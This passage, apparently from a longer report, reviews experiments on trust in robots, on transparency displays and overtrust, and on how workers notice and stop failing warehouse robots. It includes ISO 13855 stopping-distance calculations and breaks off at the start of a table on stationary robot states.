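Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested how an explanation affects trust. They sent 82 people, mostly university students, on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot that chose the route. In training, the robot crossed a river by the planned bridge, but during the mission it left the planned route before the river came into view. It did so silently for half of the participants. For the other half, a synthetic voice gave regular updates and explained that the river had dried up, so a faster route was available.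 Half of each group then learned that they had arrived two minutes early, while the rest learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale four times during the mission. The silent robot's rating fell when it left the route, while the rating of the robot that gave updates held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The updates had made no difference during training, when everything went to plan, so people seem to need explanations mainly when a machine does something unexpected. The updates didn't measurably increase participants' mental workload or distract them from a second task, counting barrels along the way.

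At the end of the mission, trust was 1.6 points higher when the robot had succeeded and 0.8 points higher when it had explained itself. The two effects were independent, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect of failure. Trust in the robot that failed but explained itself ended about 0.8 points below trust in the silent robot that succeeded, but with some 20 people in each group this difference was not statistically significant.

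Kox and colleagues conclude that explanations stop trust from eroding unjustly. This fits the group whose robot had found a faster route, but the same explanation also protected trust in the group whose robot made a decision that ruined the mission. To improve calibration, the message needed to help people tell a good detour from a bad one. It covered the robot's action and its reason, which are levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model, but left out uncertainty, which belongs to level 3. A message such as "Faster route found, ground not checked" might have produced lower trust and better judgement.

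The experiment measured ratings only. Participants had to stay close to the robot throughout, so nobody could show distrust by taking the bridge.

### Reporting a failure

An explanation repairs much less trust once a robot has clearly failed. Glawe and colleagues put 39 people in a virtual warehouse with a robot arm that was supposed to fetch packages from a shelf. Each person did six tasks. The robot worked in two, its gripper failed in two, and it knocked over a shelf in the other two. After one failure of each kind, a screen beside the robot showed what had happened and what to do next. The participant then had to climb a staircase and get the package without the robot's help.

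On a six-point scale, trust averaged 4.04 after tasks in which the robot worked, 2.57 after failures without a message and 2.85 after failures with one. The message therefore restored about a fifth of the lost trust (calculated from the published averages). Glawe and colleagues suggest that other aspects of the communication may need to change before trust recovers fully. But this robot failed in four of six tasks, and the message did not make the next failure less likely, so a participant whose trust had returned to 4.04 would have trusted the robot much more than its performance justified.

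The message also raised participants' ratings of their own autonomy, meaning how far they felt they were acting by choice, by about a quarter of a point, although their only option with or without it was to take the stairs. All of these results are ratings, and only three of the 39 participants worked in production.

People can also lose more trust than a failure warrants. In Roesler's (2023) *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another. An industrial robot arm pointed to the disk to move and then to the peg where it should go, and participants checked its directions against a printed solution. After three towers without a mistake, the robot gave one wrong direction. Average trust on a 100-point scale dropped from 85 to 64, and perceived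 reliability from 94 to 66.

The robot's actual record was much better than that. A four-disk tower takes 15 moves, so it had given at least 45 correct directions before its mistake. A simple statistical estimate for someone with no prior knowledge of the robot is

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

This gives 46/47, or 98 per cent, before the mistake and 46/48, or 96 per cent, after it. The estimate falls by two points, while participants' ratings fell by 27. That drop looks excessive for a robot with this record, although a rating out of 100 isn't a forecast, and someone might reasonably suspect that one wrong direction was a sign of a lasting software fault.

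Roesler expected people to forgive a mistake more readily if a person might have made it too. Half of the participants saw a wrong move that the rules allowed, and the other half saw the robot break the rules by directing a larger disk onto a smaller one. General trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who saw the permitted move rated the robot higher on "purpose", which concerns its intentions, but they were no more likely to think that they could have made the mistake themselves, so it is unclear whether comprehensibility caused the difference in ratings. Everyone was told to press a mock emergency button when the robot went wrong, so the button presses don't measure trust, and this experiment also relies on ratings.

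These reactions create a problem for a manufacturer that wants its robots to report their faults. Suppose a robot drops one box in ten, picks it up again and delivers it. Workers who see only the deliveries will think it never drops anything. If the robot starts to report its drops, their trust will fall at once, and it should, because they now know to keep their feet out from under the gripper. Once workers have learned that the robot reports nearly all its drops, they can also take a shift without reports as evidence that it is working well.

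A fault report could include the robot's record to limit any overreaction. "Box dropped, 1 of the last 50" gives a worker more information than "box dropped". It would be worth testing whether people use the number, since Roesler's participants had watched the robot build up a good record and still lowered their ratings of it a lot.

### What apologies and explanations can repair

Researchers who study trust repair distinguish failures of ability (the robot can't do the task), integrity (it isn't honest) and benevolence (it seems to mean harm). An explanation can help after a failure of ability if it lets the worker predict when the robot will fail again. For example, a worker who is told "The gripper slips on wet boxes" can trust the robot with dry boxes and watch it with wet ones.

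An apology doesn't tell workers what has changed since the failure. It might help if they thought the robot had acted in bad faith, but factory robots rarely give that impression. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, ratings of the robot's ability fell when it left the route, but ratings of its benevolence barely changed, so an apology would have little to repair. Even if an apology restored confidence in the robot's ability, it would give workers no reason to expect better performance. Glawe and colleagues note that there is still no consensus on the best way to restore trust after a failure. For a robot beside a worker, it would be sensible to fix the fault, then report what has changed, and leave out the apology if it delays either.

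### Friendly and fluent displays

A display can raise trust even when the robot itself doesn't change. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) had 30 people ask for household items such as water or snacks, which a wheeled robot with an arm fetched from another room. Each person tried two versions. In one, the robot worked out of sight and reported nothing unless the task finally failed. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the participant and reported each stage by voice and on a tablet. After a failure, Pepper also asked for permission before the wheeled robot tried again.

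Participants rated the version with Pepper as significantly more dependable, and 83 per cent preferred it. The software that moved the fetching robot, grasped the objects and recovered from failures was identical in both versions, so the higher rating was not evidence that the robot had become better at fetching. Part of the higher rating may still be deserved, because the scale covered people's sense of control as well as reliability, and they had more control when Pepper asked for permission.

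Zhao and colleagues also used video to code how much of the time participants faced areas relevant to the task, and found an increase from 16 to 85 per cent with Pepper. This shows that the reports held people's attention, but not that people relied on the robot. Someone may watch a progress display because they distrust the robot, or because they are waiting for a snack and have little else to look at. This does no harm at home, but a worker with a loaded cart or a knife in her hand can't spend most of her time watching another machine's progress. A similar display in a factory would need to be brief and interrupt her only when she needs to act.

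The way a robot is introduced may affect how well people think they understand it. Roesler's written instructions introduced a robot arm to some participants as a colleague called Paul and to others as a tool called PR-5. Both groups saw the same movements and received no extra information about how the robot worked, but participants rated Paul 3.0 out of 4 for transparency and PR-5 2.6. Roesler warns that this illusion of transparency could give people a wrong idea of the robot. The evidence is weak because the study had fewer participants than planned, general trust did not differ between the groups, and people did not rate Paul as more human-like.

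In its guidance on trust, the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) recommends giving robots human-like cues only where they improve performance on the task or help people and robots coordinate. Human-like arm movements, for example, seem to help people respond faster and more accurately when they pick up and place objects with a robot. But the agency warns that workers who credit a robot with abilities it lacks could be at risk in physically dangerous tasks, and that misread movements could lead to collisions. The Amazon worker who admired a robot's brakes took this kind of risk even though the robot had no friendly face.

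Manufacturers could test a friendly display by fitting it to both a reliable robot and an unreliable one. If workers' trust in both rises equally, the display makes them more confident without helping them tell the robots apart. The display improves calibration if it widens the gap between workers' trust in the reliable robot and their trust in the unreliable one, even if average trust falls.

### Following a robot despite its mistakes

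Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people interacted with a home robot that either worked correctly or had obvious faults, and the robot then made some unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but the faults didn't seem to have much effect on whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, for instance whether its effects could be undone.

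Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its abilities justify. In the best-known example, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

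Later experiments, including those by Glawe and colleagues and by Roesler, found that people's trust falls sharply after a robot fails. The evacuation result is consistent with this, because the later experiments asked people for their opinion when they had time to think, whereas the earlier one recorded what people did in a smoky hallway. Kox and colleagues cite research in which people under high mental load kept relying on a system they had come to trust less. A worker in a hurry may do the same. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda from a workshop with 25 participants, connects overtrust with automation bias and with mistaken beliefs about what the technology can do. A display can correct such beliefs, but workers also need time to act on the information.

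In *How Humans Comply With a (Potentially) Faulty Robot*, Simon, Guérin and colleagues (2023) measured how people complied with a robot in an industrial setting. The robot made requests based on partial information, so some could be mistaken. For example, such a robot might ask for parts from a colleague's bench because it has no data showing that the warehouse has plenty. The researchers varied two kinds of information. "Robot-to-human" transparency concerns the robot itself, such as its reasoning and the limits of what it can see. "Robot-of-human" transparency concerns the information the robot has about people, such as whether a colleague is busy.

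When the robot provided the second kind of information as well as the first, people's compliance changed, and so did the role of trust and perceived risk in it. Task performance and completion time also varied with the type of transparency, but mental workload did not. The result complicates the use of compliance as a measure of trust. A worker who learns that her colleague is overloaded may refuse the robot's request out of consideration for him, even if she believes the robot is right. She may also accept a doubtful request because disputing it takes longer than handing over the parts. To find out whether transparency improves reliance, researchers have to count how often people accept correct requests and refuse mistaken ones, since a change in total compliance could come from a change in either.

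### Displays compared with speed and path

A robot's actions seem to affect trust more than its displays do. In the mission with the four-legged robot, the outcome affected final ratings twice as much as the explanation did. In the virtual warehouse, unexplained failures lowered trust by about 1.5 points, and the message restored 0.3 points. The experiments used different scales and situations, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but the robot's actions had the larger effect in both.

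The evidence on perceived safety fits this pattern. Workers in the Hamburg experiment reacted mainly to the truck's path, and neither that experiment nor Han and colleagues' shows that lights alone make people feel safer.

Unlike a display, a change to a robot's speed or path can also make workers safer directly, which justifies their added confidence. At half the speed, a robot with the same brakes needs about a quarter of the braking distance, and a collision involves a quarter of the energy. A worker who feels safer near the slower robot is right, whether or not she knows why. Adding a friendly light to the fast robot makes her safer only if the light helps her keep out of the way. If it only makes her more comfortable, she may walk closer to a robot that still needs just as much room to stop.

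Slower robots take longer to make deliveries, and robots can't take wider paths around workers in an aisle barely wider than a cart. A company could limit the delays by slowing its robots only where their sensors are less reliable, such as on reflective floors. The lower speed would reduce the danger there even for a worker who hadn't noticed a robot's display. But she might think the robot had slowed because it had detected her. A short message on the robot, such as "sensors less reliable here", would warn her to keep her distance.

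## Whether transparency helps people catch failures

A worker can correct a robot's failure only if she is attentive at the right moment, and people watch reliable machines less closely. A worker who reads "sensors less reliable here" may trust the robot the right amount and still be looking at her cart when it fails. Designers hope to offset this inattention by having machines show what they are doing.

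### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the SAT model, called this problem the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). In her account, it gets worse as automation increases and as it becomes more reliable. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, give the example of a passenger ship whose crew trusted its automatic navigation too much. The ship ran aground after about a day, costing more than $7 million.

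Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, trace the loss of awareness to three causes. People check a machine less once they trust it. They may also get less feedback, because the machine now does things that they used to see and feel. And they are less engaged, because people take in less by watching than by doing the work. A transparent display supplies missing feedback, but it doesn't make anyone look at it or think about what it shows.

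Missing feedback can be disastrous by itself. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which an automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. It cites emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant MCAS to run without pilots noticing.

Experiments support Endsley's claim about the amount of automation. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that with more automation, people did better in routine operation and tended to have less work. But they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. An AMR goes further still, because it both chooses its route and drives it.

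Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe how people lose awareness of an automated process. Some stop looking at the process and don't notice that the automation has failed, or follow its advice without looking at the data behind it. Others notice the failure but don't understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. A clearer explanation could help the second group but not the first, who wouldn't be looking at it.

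### A review of 17 studies

To find out whether transparency helps, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 that compared more and less transparent versions of a system in safety-critical work. About half of the 17 were military studies. Twelve (71 per cent) used participants without expertise in the job, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, who were nuclear operators in one study, airline pilots in another and car drivers in the other two.

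The results were mostly favourable. Nine studies measured situation awareness, and transparency either improved it or made no difference. Only two studies found that transparency increased mental workload. However, the results depended on what people had to do:

- In six studies, people accepted or rejected a machine's proposals. In three of these, transparency helped them accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of the incorrect ones.
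- In five, people supervised a machine and took over when necessary. Most of these studies found better awareness, lower workload or better performance.
- In six, people only watched. Awareness and workload showed no consistent pattern, and nobody had to intervene, so these studies can't show whether transparency would have helped anyone correct a failure.

Drone experiments by Chen, Campbell, Gonzalez and Coppin are among the most encouraging for oversight. Their display showed a drone's past, present and planned flight path, and the drone could send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators with this information were more aware of the situation, reported less workload and began evasive manoeuvres sooner. That message specified what the operator needed to take over and what the drone could still do. An alert such as "Path blocked: move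 pallet" similarly shows a worker in an aisle what the robot needs them to do.

The only robotics study was less encouraging. Guznov and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simple robot and put it back on course whenever it left its track. The robot reported what it saw and did, for example that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. A more transparent version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. The addition improved neither awareness nor performance, and it increased workload, probably because people had more to read. Most people can guess why a robot would steer around an obstacle, so the result is stronger evidence against redundant explanations than against transparency in general.

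Some of the reported gains in awareness may also be gains in confidence. Researchers measure awareness in several ways. In SAGAT, they interrupt the task and ask questions with right and wrong answers. In SART, people rate their own awareness. One of the 17 studies used both, and only SAGAT showed a benefit. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure how aware people think they are. A worker who wrongly thinks she knows what a robot will do would score well on such a scale.

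All 17 studies compared less information with more, which makes it hard to separate the value of a particular message from the effect of having more to read. Skraaning and colleagues found a related problem in experiments based on the three SAT levels. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, and performance did not always improve from one level to the next. Skraaning and colleagues describe the gains in awareness in one experiment as small but report η² = 0.6 to 0.7, a very large effect that would mean the display accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in people's scores. They probably meant 0.06 to 0.07, a medium effect by the usual convention.

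### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. The experiments are especially useful because experts did their own kind of work in a simulated plant, and because transparency helped in two of the experiments and did some harm in the third.

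In the first two, operators ran the plant while automatic controllers handled individual components. The more transparent versions showed each controller's activity on the plant display, beside the component it handled. They also had separate displays for watching controllers and programs in detail, and spoken reports of what the automation was doing. In the third, one automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold while operators watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the current step, alerts, planned actions, and past and ongoing activities. Operators without these displays had to work out what was happening from the plant's own readings.

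The table compares each transparent version with its less transparent counterpart, as van de Merwe and colleagues report the results.

| Measure | Individual components (experiments 1 and 2) | Plant-wide agent (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checking plant information | More often | Less often |
| Responding to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
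| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in 1, better in 2 | No difference |

The difference in awareness between the first two experiments may come from what the spoken reports covered. The reports in the first experiment covered only which equipment had failed, while awareness improved in the second when they also explained why it had failed. However, the second experiment measured awareness with SART, a self-rating scale, so the operators may only have felt better informed.

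Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two explanations for the third experiment. The operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, or the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Overloaded operators would probably have reported a higher workload, but these operators didn't. The second explanation fits better, because someone can spend less time looking at the plant without feeling any busier.

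The separate location of the displays can't be the whole explanation, though, because the transparent versions in the first two experiments also included some separate displays. The plant-wide agent can't have caused the harm by itself either, since operators in both versions of the third experiment worked with it, but it may have contributed in combination with the displays. Operators without the new displays had to study the plant's readings to follow the agent, which may have helped them spot deviations. Operators with the displays didn't have to do this, so they looked at the readings less.

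To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same information about the same agent both beside the components and on separate screens. Until then, the experiments support only the conclusion that people can learn more about a machine from a display while noticing less of what is happening around it. A warehouse supervisor who used to find blocked aisles by looking down them could miss more of them after getting a detailed screen of robot activity.

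### Accepting right advice and catching wrong advice

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes. They had 193 people, mostly students, choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A computer aid compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, adjusted for conditions such as thunderstorms, and recommended one. The aid gave accurate information and the right recommendation in 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for the others. In the remaining missions it left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, which sometimes led it to recommend the wrong vehicle.

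All participants saw the scores that the aid had calculated. Half also saw a symbol for each condition it had considered and how much it had added to or subtracted from the score. They could find the mistake by comparing these with the map.

This extra detail helped when the aid recommended the right vehicle. People chose that vehicle and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate in 94 per cent of these cases, compared with 88 per cent without the detail. The effect was close to large (partial η² = 0.13, where the usual threshold is 0.14). Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and workload was slightly lower. Without the detail, people did much worse with the 65 per cent aid than with the 90 per cent aid (d = 1.06, or about one standard deviation), but with it the two groups did about equally well.

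Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency reduced "disuse", the rejection of correct advice. That may overstate the result, because participants also failed on this measure if they accepted the advice but misjudged the information behind it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from participants spotting errors that didn't affect the choice of vehicle.

Showing people the aid's calculations made no measurable difference to how often they rejected a wrong vehicle recommendation. With the 90 per cent reliable aid, people who saw the calculations rejected 65 per cent of wrong recommendations, and people who didn't see them rejected 67 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people scrutinised the reliable aid's calculations less. They did not track participants' eyes, so they can't tell whether people failed to look at the calculations or looked and failed to understand them.

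The experiment only partly supports the idea that people miss more failures when an aid is more reliable. People who saw the calculations rejected 76 per cent of the wrong recommendations from the aid that was 65 per cent reliable, and 65 per cent of those from the aid that was 90 per cent reliable (d = 0.43, a small to medium effect). Reliability made no significant difference among people who didn't see the calculations. The rejection rates for the more reliable aid are also imprecise, because it gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

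Even if the fall is real, it is no argument for a less reliable machine. Suppose that every mistake leads to a wrong recommendation and that people reject wrong recommendations at the rates above. Out of 100 recommendations:

uncaught errors with the 65 per cent aid = 35 × (1 − 0.76) = 8.4

uncaught errors with the 90 per cent aid = 10 × (1 − 0.65) = 3.5

The better aid makes 71 per cent fewer errors, but uncaught errors fall by only 58 per cent because people catch a smaller share of its errors. A company would therefore overestimate the benefit of an upgrade if it assumed its staff would still catch the same share of failures.

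A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found more positive results for transparency. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people and automation working together and a medium effect on their speed. The analysis covered both normal operation and failures. By convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a transparent system ahead of about 79 per cent of people without one. Transparency also increased awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

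Gegoff and colleagues' experiment shows how overall accuracy can improve without people catching more failures. If a machine is right nine times out of ten, the best response is usually to go along with it. A display that encourages people to go along with the machine can therefore raise their average accuracy even if they miss just as many errors.

### How added information can get in the way

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people monitored a simulated robotic member of an infantry squad. As the researchers added symbols for the robot's motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty, people's gaze rested longer on the display. This seems to have improved their understanding of the robot. But a factory worker who spends longer looking at a robot's screen has less time to watch for other hazards, such as forklifts.

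Even a single indicator can take up too much attention. Hinss and colleagues recall an Eastern Air Lines crash in Florida in which the pilot, co-pilot and flight engineer were so occupied with a broken light bulb that they did not notice the aircraft losing altitude. The bulb was in a landing gear indicator. A robot that shows equally prominent messages for a dirty sensor and a failing brake could distract a worker in a similar way.

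Fatigue makes some displays less useful as a shift goes on. Hinss and colleagues review an experiment in which people's deliberate attention had weakened after 35 minutes, but their response to things that caught their attention had not. In other experiments lasting one to three hours, tired people became slower and less accurate when switching tasks, but a cue to switch reduced the difficulty. A worker near the end of her shift may forget to check a small status screen but still notice a lamp that starts to flash. But people respond less to alerts they have seen many times.

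Information can also make people too ready to agree with a machine. Gegoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used automation less accurately when it was more transparent, because they had become biased towards agreeing with it. One plausible reason is that people judge an explanation by whether it makes sense and don't check whether its facts are true. For example, "Waiting for a person to clear" is a sensible reason for a robot to stand still, but the robot would display the same message if its camera had mistaken a coat on a hook for a person. Research has also found that people accept advice more often and respond faster when it matches their own way of solving a problem, which is useful only if the advice is right.

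Designers could reduce this bias by showing the evidence as well as the conclusion. If the robot displayed its camera image with a box around the supposed person, anyone who looked at it would see the coat. But inspecting an image takes longer than reading a sentence, so an image suits an assigned operator with a screen better than someone walking past.

### From the control room to the aisle

In all 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants were assigned to use, supervise or watch the machine. More recent experiments have also looked at operators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. In 2026 the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reported an aviation experiment that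 compared transparent with opaque displays and voluntary with forced handoffs of control. The handoff comparison usually doesn't apply to workers passing a warehouse robot, because they don't control it.

None of the experiments described here measured how often bystanders notice that a robot has failed. The study with seemingly uncertain robots on city streets comes closest, but its count of people who helped doesn't give the share of failures that passers-by noticed. LeMasurier and colleagues measured whether people noticed a robot arm's signals, but their participants sat at the robot's table and shared its task. A direct test would have workers push carts past robots that occasionally fail, with and without a state display. Researchers would record which failures the workers noticed, how soon they noticed them, and whether the display made them miss anything else.

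The operators' results may not carry over to nearby workers, partly because workers may have less time to decide. Even with the more transparent aid, correct decisions in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment took 13.5 seconds on average, in which time a robot driving at 1.6 metres per second covers about 22 metres. If a worker walking towards the oncoming robot at 1.2 metres per second spends two seconds reading its screen, the gap between them closes by 5.6 metres. She may therefore not get the benefits that operators get from seeing a machine's reasoning unless the robot has already stopped.

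She also looks at the robot only now and then. If she glances at it every *T* seconds and it shows a warning for *D* seconds, the chance that a glance falls within the warning is

P(seen) = D / T, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a worker glances at a robot every 20 seconds and its warning lasts three. She has a 15 per cent chance of seeing the warning, and if 80 per cent of workers understand it, a 12 per cent chance of both seeing and understanding it. A warning that every worker understood would raise this to only 15 per cent, while leaving the original warning on for 20 seconds would raise it to 80 per cent. A longer warning helps when the robot is stuck or has a worn brake, but not when it will hit her in three seconds. Then the warning has to attract her attention with a sound or a flash, and the robot should be stopping whether or not she notices.

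In other ways, the worker is better placed than an operator. Long hours of passive watching are less of a problem for her because she has her own work to do. She can look to see whether a message such as "obstacle ahead" is true, although she can't do this for a message about the robot's brakes. A lamp on the robot is next to what it describes, like the component information in the first two nuclear experiments. An app that lists every robot's status is more like the separate displays in the third, and she would have to look away from the aisle to read it.

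## How workers stop or correct a robot in time

A worker who notices that a robot is failing and works out why still needs a way to act. Stepping back is often the best choice because it requires no button, training or permission. Her other options depend on her job and where she is standing.

| Action | Who can normally take it | From where | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step away | Anyone with room to move | Where she stands | None |
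| Press an emergency stop | Anyone who can reach one | The robot's body, a fixed post or a handheld pendant | It stops until someone resets it and gives a new start command |
| Pause the task | The operator, sometimes a co-worker | A screen or a button on the robot | It halts with its power on |
| Clear an obstacle | Anyone strong enough | Beside the robot, often in its path | It may start again by itself |
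| Call a technician | Anyone who knows whom to call | Anywhere | None until the technician arrives |
| Isolate the power | Trained and authorised staff | The robot's main switch | It cannot start until they remove their locks |

Who can use an emergency stop depends on where it is. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, writes in *Built for the Real World* that Digit's third generation had only a remote emergency stop for safety. The company later added a pendant that let the customer's own staff intervene. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) describes a pendant for the new Digit 5 that lets a human manager stop a robot immediately. A worker without the pendant has to get the manager's attention or, if the robot has a stop button on its body, walk up to the robot and press it.

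Where several robots share an aisle, a worker has to know which of them each button stops. She may press the wrong button if each one stops a single robot, but a button that stops them all halts every delivery. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the industrial robot standard that deals with complete installations, covers this choice under "span of control", according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

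An emergency stop isn't enough to protect someone inside a robot's enclosure, because a colleague can reset it without knowing she is there. Before entering, she should switch off the power supply, lock the switch with her own padlock, release stored energy such as compressed air or a raised load, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off. If two people go in, each adds a lock, so neither can restart the robot while the other is inside.

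### Five metres in an aisle

Take a worker and a robot that approach each other at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. They close a gap of 5 metres in

5 / (1.6 + 1.6) = 1.56 seconds

Drivers typically take 1 to 1.5 seconds to start braking for something unexpected, with a foot already near the pedal. If a worker similarly needs 1.25 seconds to notice the robot, decide and press a stop button already in her hand, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time. That leaves one metre, but the robot in the earlier collision example needed 1.5 metres to stop. If the button is on a post three metres away, walking there takes her almost two more seconds. Drivers' reaction times are only a rough guide to those of warehouse workers, but none of the robot experiments described so far timed a bystander from the first warning to the button press.

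She could step aside instead, but a loaded cart would leave her little room in the narrower Amazon walkways.

A robot's safety sensors can trigger a stop in a fraction of a second, so designers rely on protective stops for fast collisions. Displays and alerts are more useful for slower problems, such as a blocked path or worn brakes. A worker about to enter an enclosure can take as long as she likes to read a display, and a message that the arm is still under power could save her life.

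### How much distance a protective stop needs

Engineers use ISO 13855 to calculate how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain, must be from the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the minimum distance in millimetres and must be at least 100. K is the standard's assumed approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the overall response time, from the moment the safeguard detects someone until the danger has ended. D_DS is the distance a person could reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and Z is any further margin.

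This formula suits a machine that stays in one place. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the new edition also includes a dynamic calculation for mobile machines when the direction a person will come from is unknown. Robot arms that work without fences can use speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot measures its distance from people and slows or stops as they get closer. The rules for this were in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content has moved into ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions.

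When the robot moves as well, the calculation has to add its travel to the worker's:

distance = v_h × (T_r + T_b) + v_r × T_r + B + M

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the human and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_b is its braking time, B is its braking distance, and M is the margins for reach and measurement error. The table uses invented but plausible values. It assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, margins of 0.3 metres and the same brakes at both speeds.

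| | Robot at 1.6 m/s | Robot at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 1.5 s | 0.75 s |
| Worker's movement | 2.72 m | 1.52 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.32 m | 0.16 m |
| Braking distance | 1.20 m | 0.30 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Distance needed | 4.54 m | 2.28 m |

Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, so this calculation illustrates the reasoning but would not prove that a mobile robot complies. At full speed, the automatic stop takes about 4.5 of the 5 metres. The remaining 0.46 metres would give a person 0.14 seconds to react before the automatic stop had to begin. If stopping the robot depended on a worker who took 1.25 seconds to react, she and the robot would have to be about 8.5 metres apart when she could first notice it.

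The worker's own walking accounts for 60 per cent of the distance a designer must allow at full speed. The formula assumes that she keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped, so a good display doesn't shorten that distance. If she sees the lamp and stops, she ends up further from the robot than the formula assumes.

The assumed walking speed can also be too low. The previous edition of the standard (ISO, 2010) did not cover running, jumping or falling. If a worker ran at 3 metres per second, the full-speed robot in the table would need 6.9 metres instead of 4.5.

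These distances explain some of the Amazon workers' requests. In a focus group reported by Fraune and Knepper, they wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.6 metres from people, especially when moving fast. Other workers wanted robots to slow down or stop at blind corners. If a robot and a worker first come into view of each other at 2.3 metres, the robot in the table can travel at no more than 0.8 metres per second to stop in time.

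A robot that strictly kept these distances would have to move very slowly or stop whenever someone passed it in a narrow walkway. It would stop so often that workers would have trouble telling whether it was faulty or just keeping its distance.

### Awareness information in place of slowing

In 2024, researchers tested giving people enough information to stay out of a robot arm's way, instead of slowing the arm when they came near. Sixteen people fetched numbered sheets of paper and laid them on a table for the arm to inspect, and did arithmetic in between. They wore augmented reality headsets that tinted their view yellow when they came within the arm's reach, orange when they entered the space it was about to cross, and red when they were almost touching it. A sound also changed with their distance from the danger. The arm kept its speed while they were in the yellow and orange zones and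 stopped only if they entered the red one.

A task took about a minute, and people spent 11.5 seconds of that in the orange zone. They entered the red zone in six of the 48 tasks and stayed at least 60 centimetres from the arm in the other 42. Thirteen of the 16 people said they felt safe, although some found the display too busy.

The researchers concluded that the arrangement was safe and pleasant to use. But they didn't test a version in which the arm slowed automatically, so the experiment can't show that their arrangement was as safe as that or more productive. The test was also low-risk, because the arm moved at an average of 0.25 metres per second, the researchers had removed sharp objects, and an observer stood by with a wireless emergency stop. Participants lost points for entering the orange and red zones, whereas a warehouse worker is more likely to lose time by keeping her distance.

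The automatic stop was still in place, and one task in eight needed it. At that rate, someone who did the task 200 times in a shift would rely on the stop 25 times. Practice would probably lower that number, but this evidence doesn't justify removing the stop.

The researchers make a reasonable case against slowing the robot for everyone who comes near. They argue that workers who aren't sure the robot will slow keep watching it anyway, and that some stay further away than necessary to avoid triggering the slowdown. In both cases the safety function takes up workers' attention or reduces output without reassuring them much. A worker who knows where the arm will move next can plan around it and feel more in control.

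The researchers say that accountability is divided in the same way as control over safety decisions, so a worker who takes over those decisions also takes on the blame for an accident. But she controls only her own movements, while her employer chose the robot's speed, the layout of the table and the number of sheets per hour. She will also be tired or distracted at times, and an automatic slowdown protects her then, while a coloured tint helps only if she responds to it. Employers could give workers the information and keep the slowdown too. Output would be lower than in the experiment, but a lapse of attention would be less likely to end in an injury.

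### What a stationary robot may do next

A stopped robot can be in any of several states that look alike from outside. People approach it because the danger seems to be over.

| State | What could make it move | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
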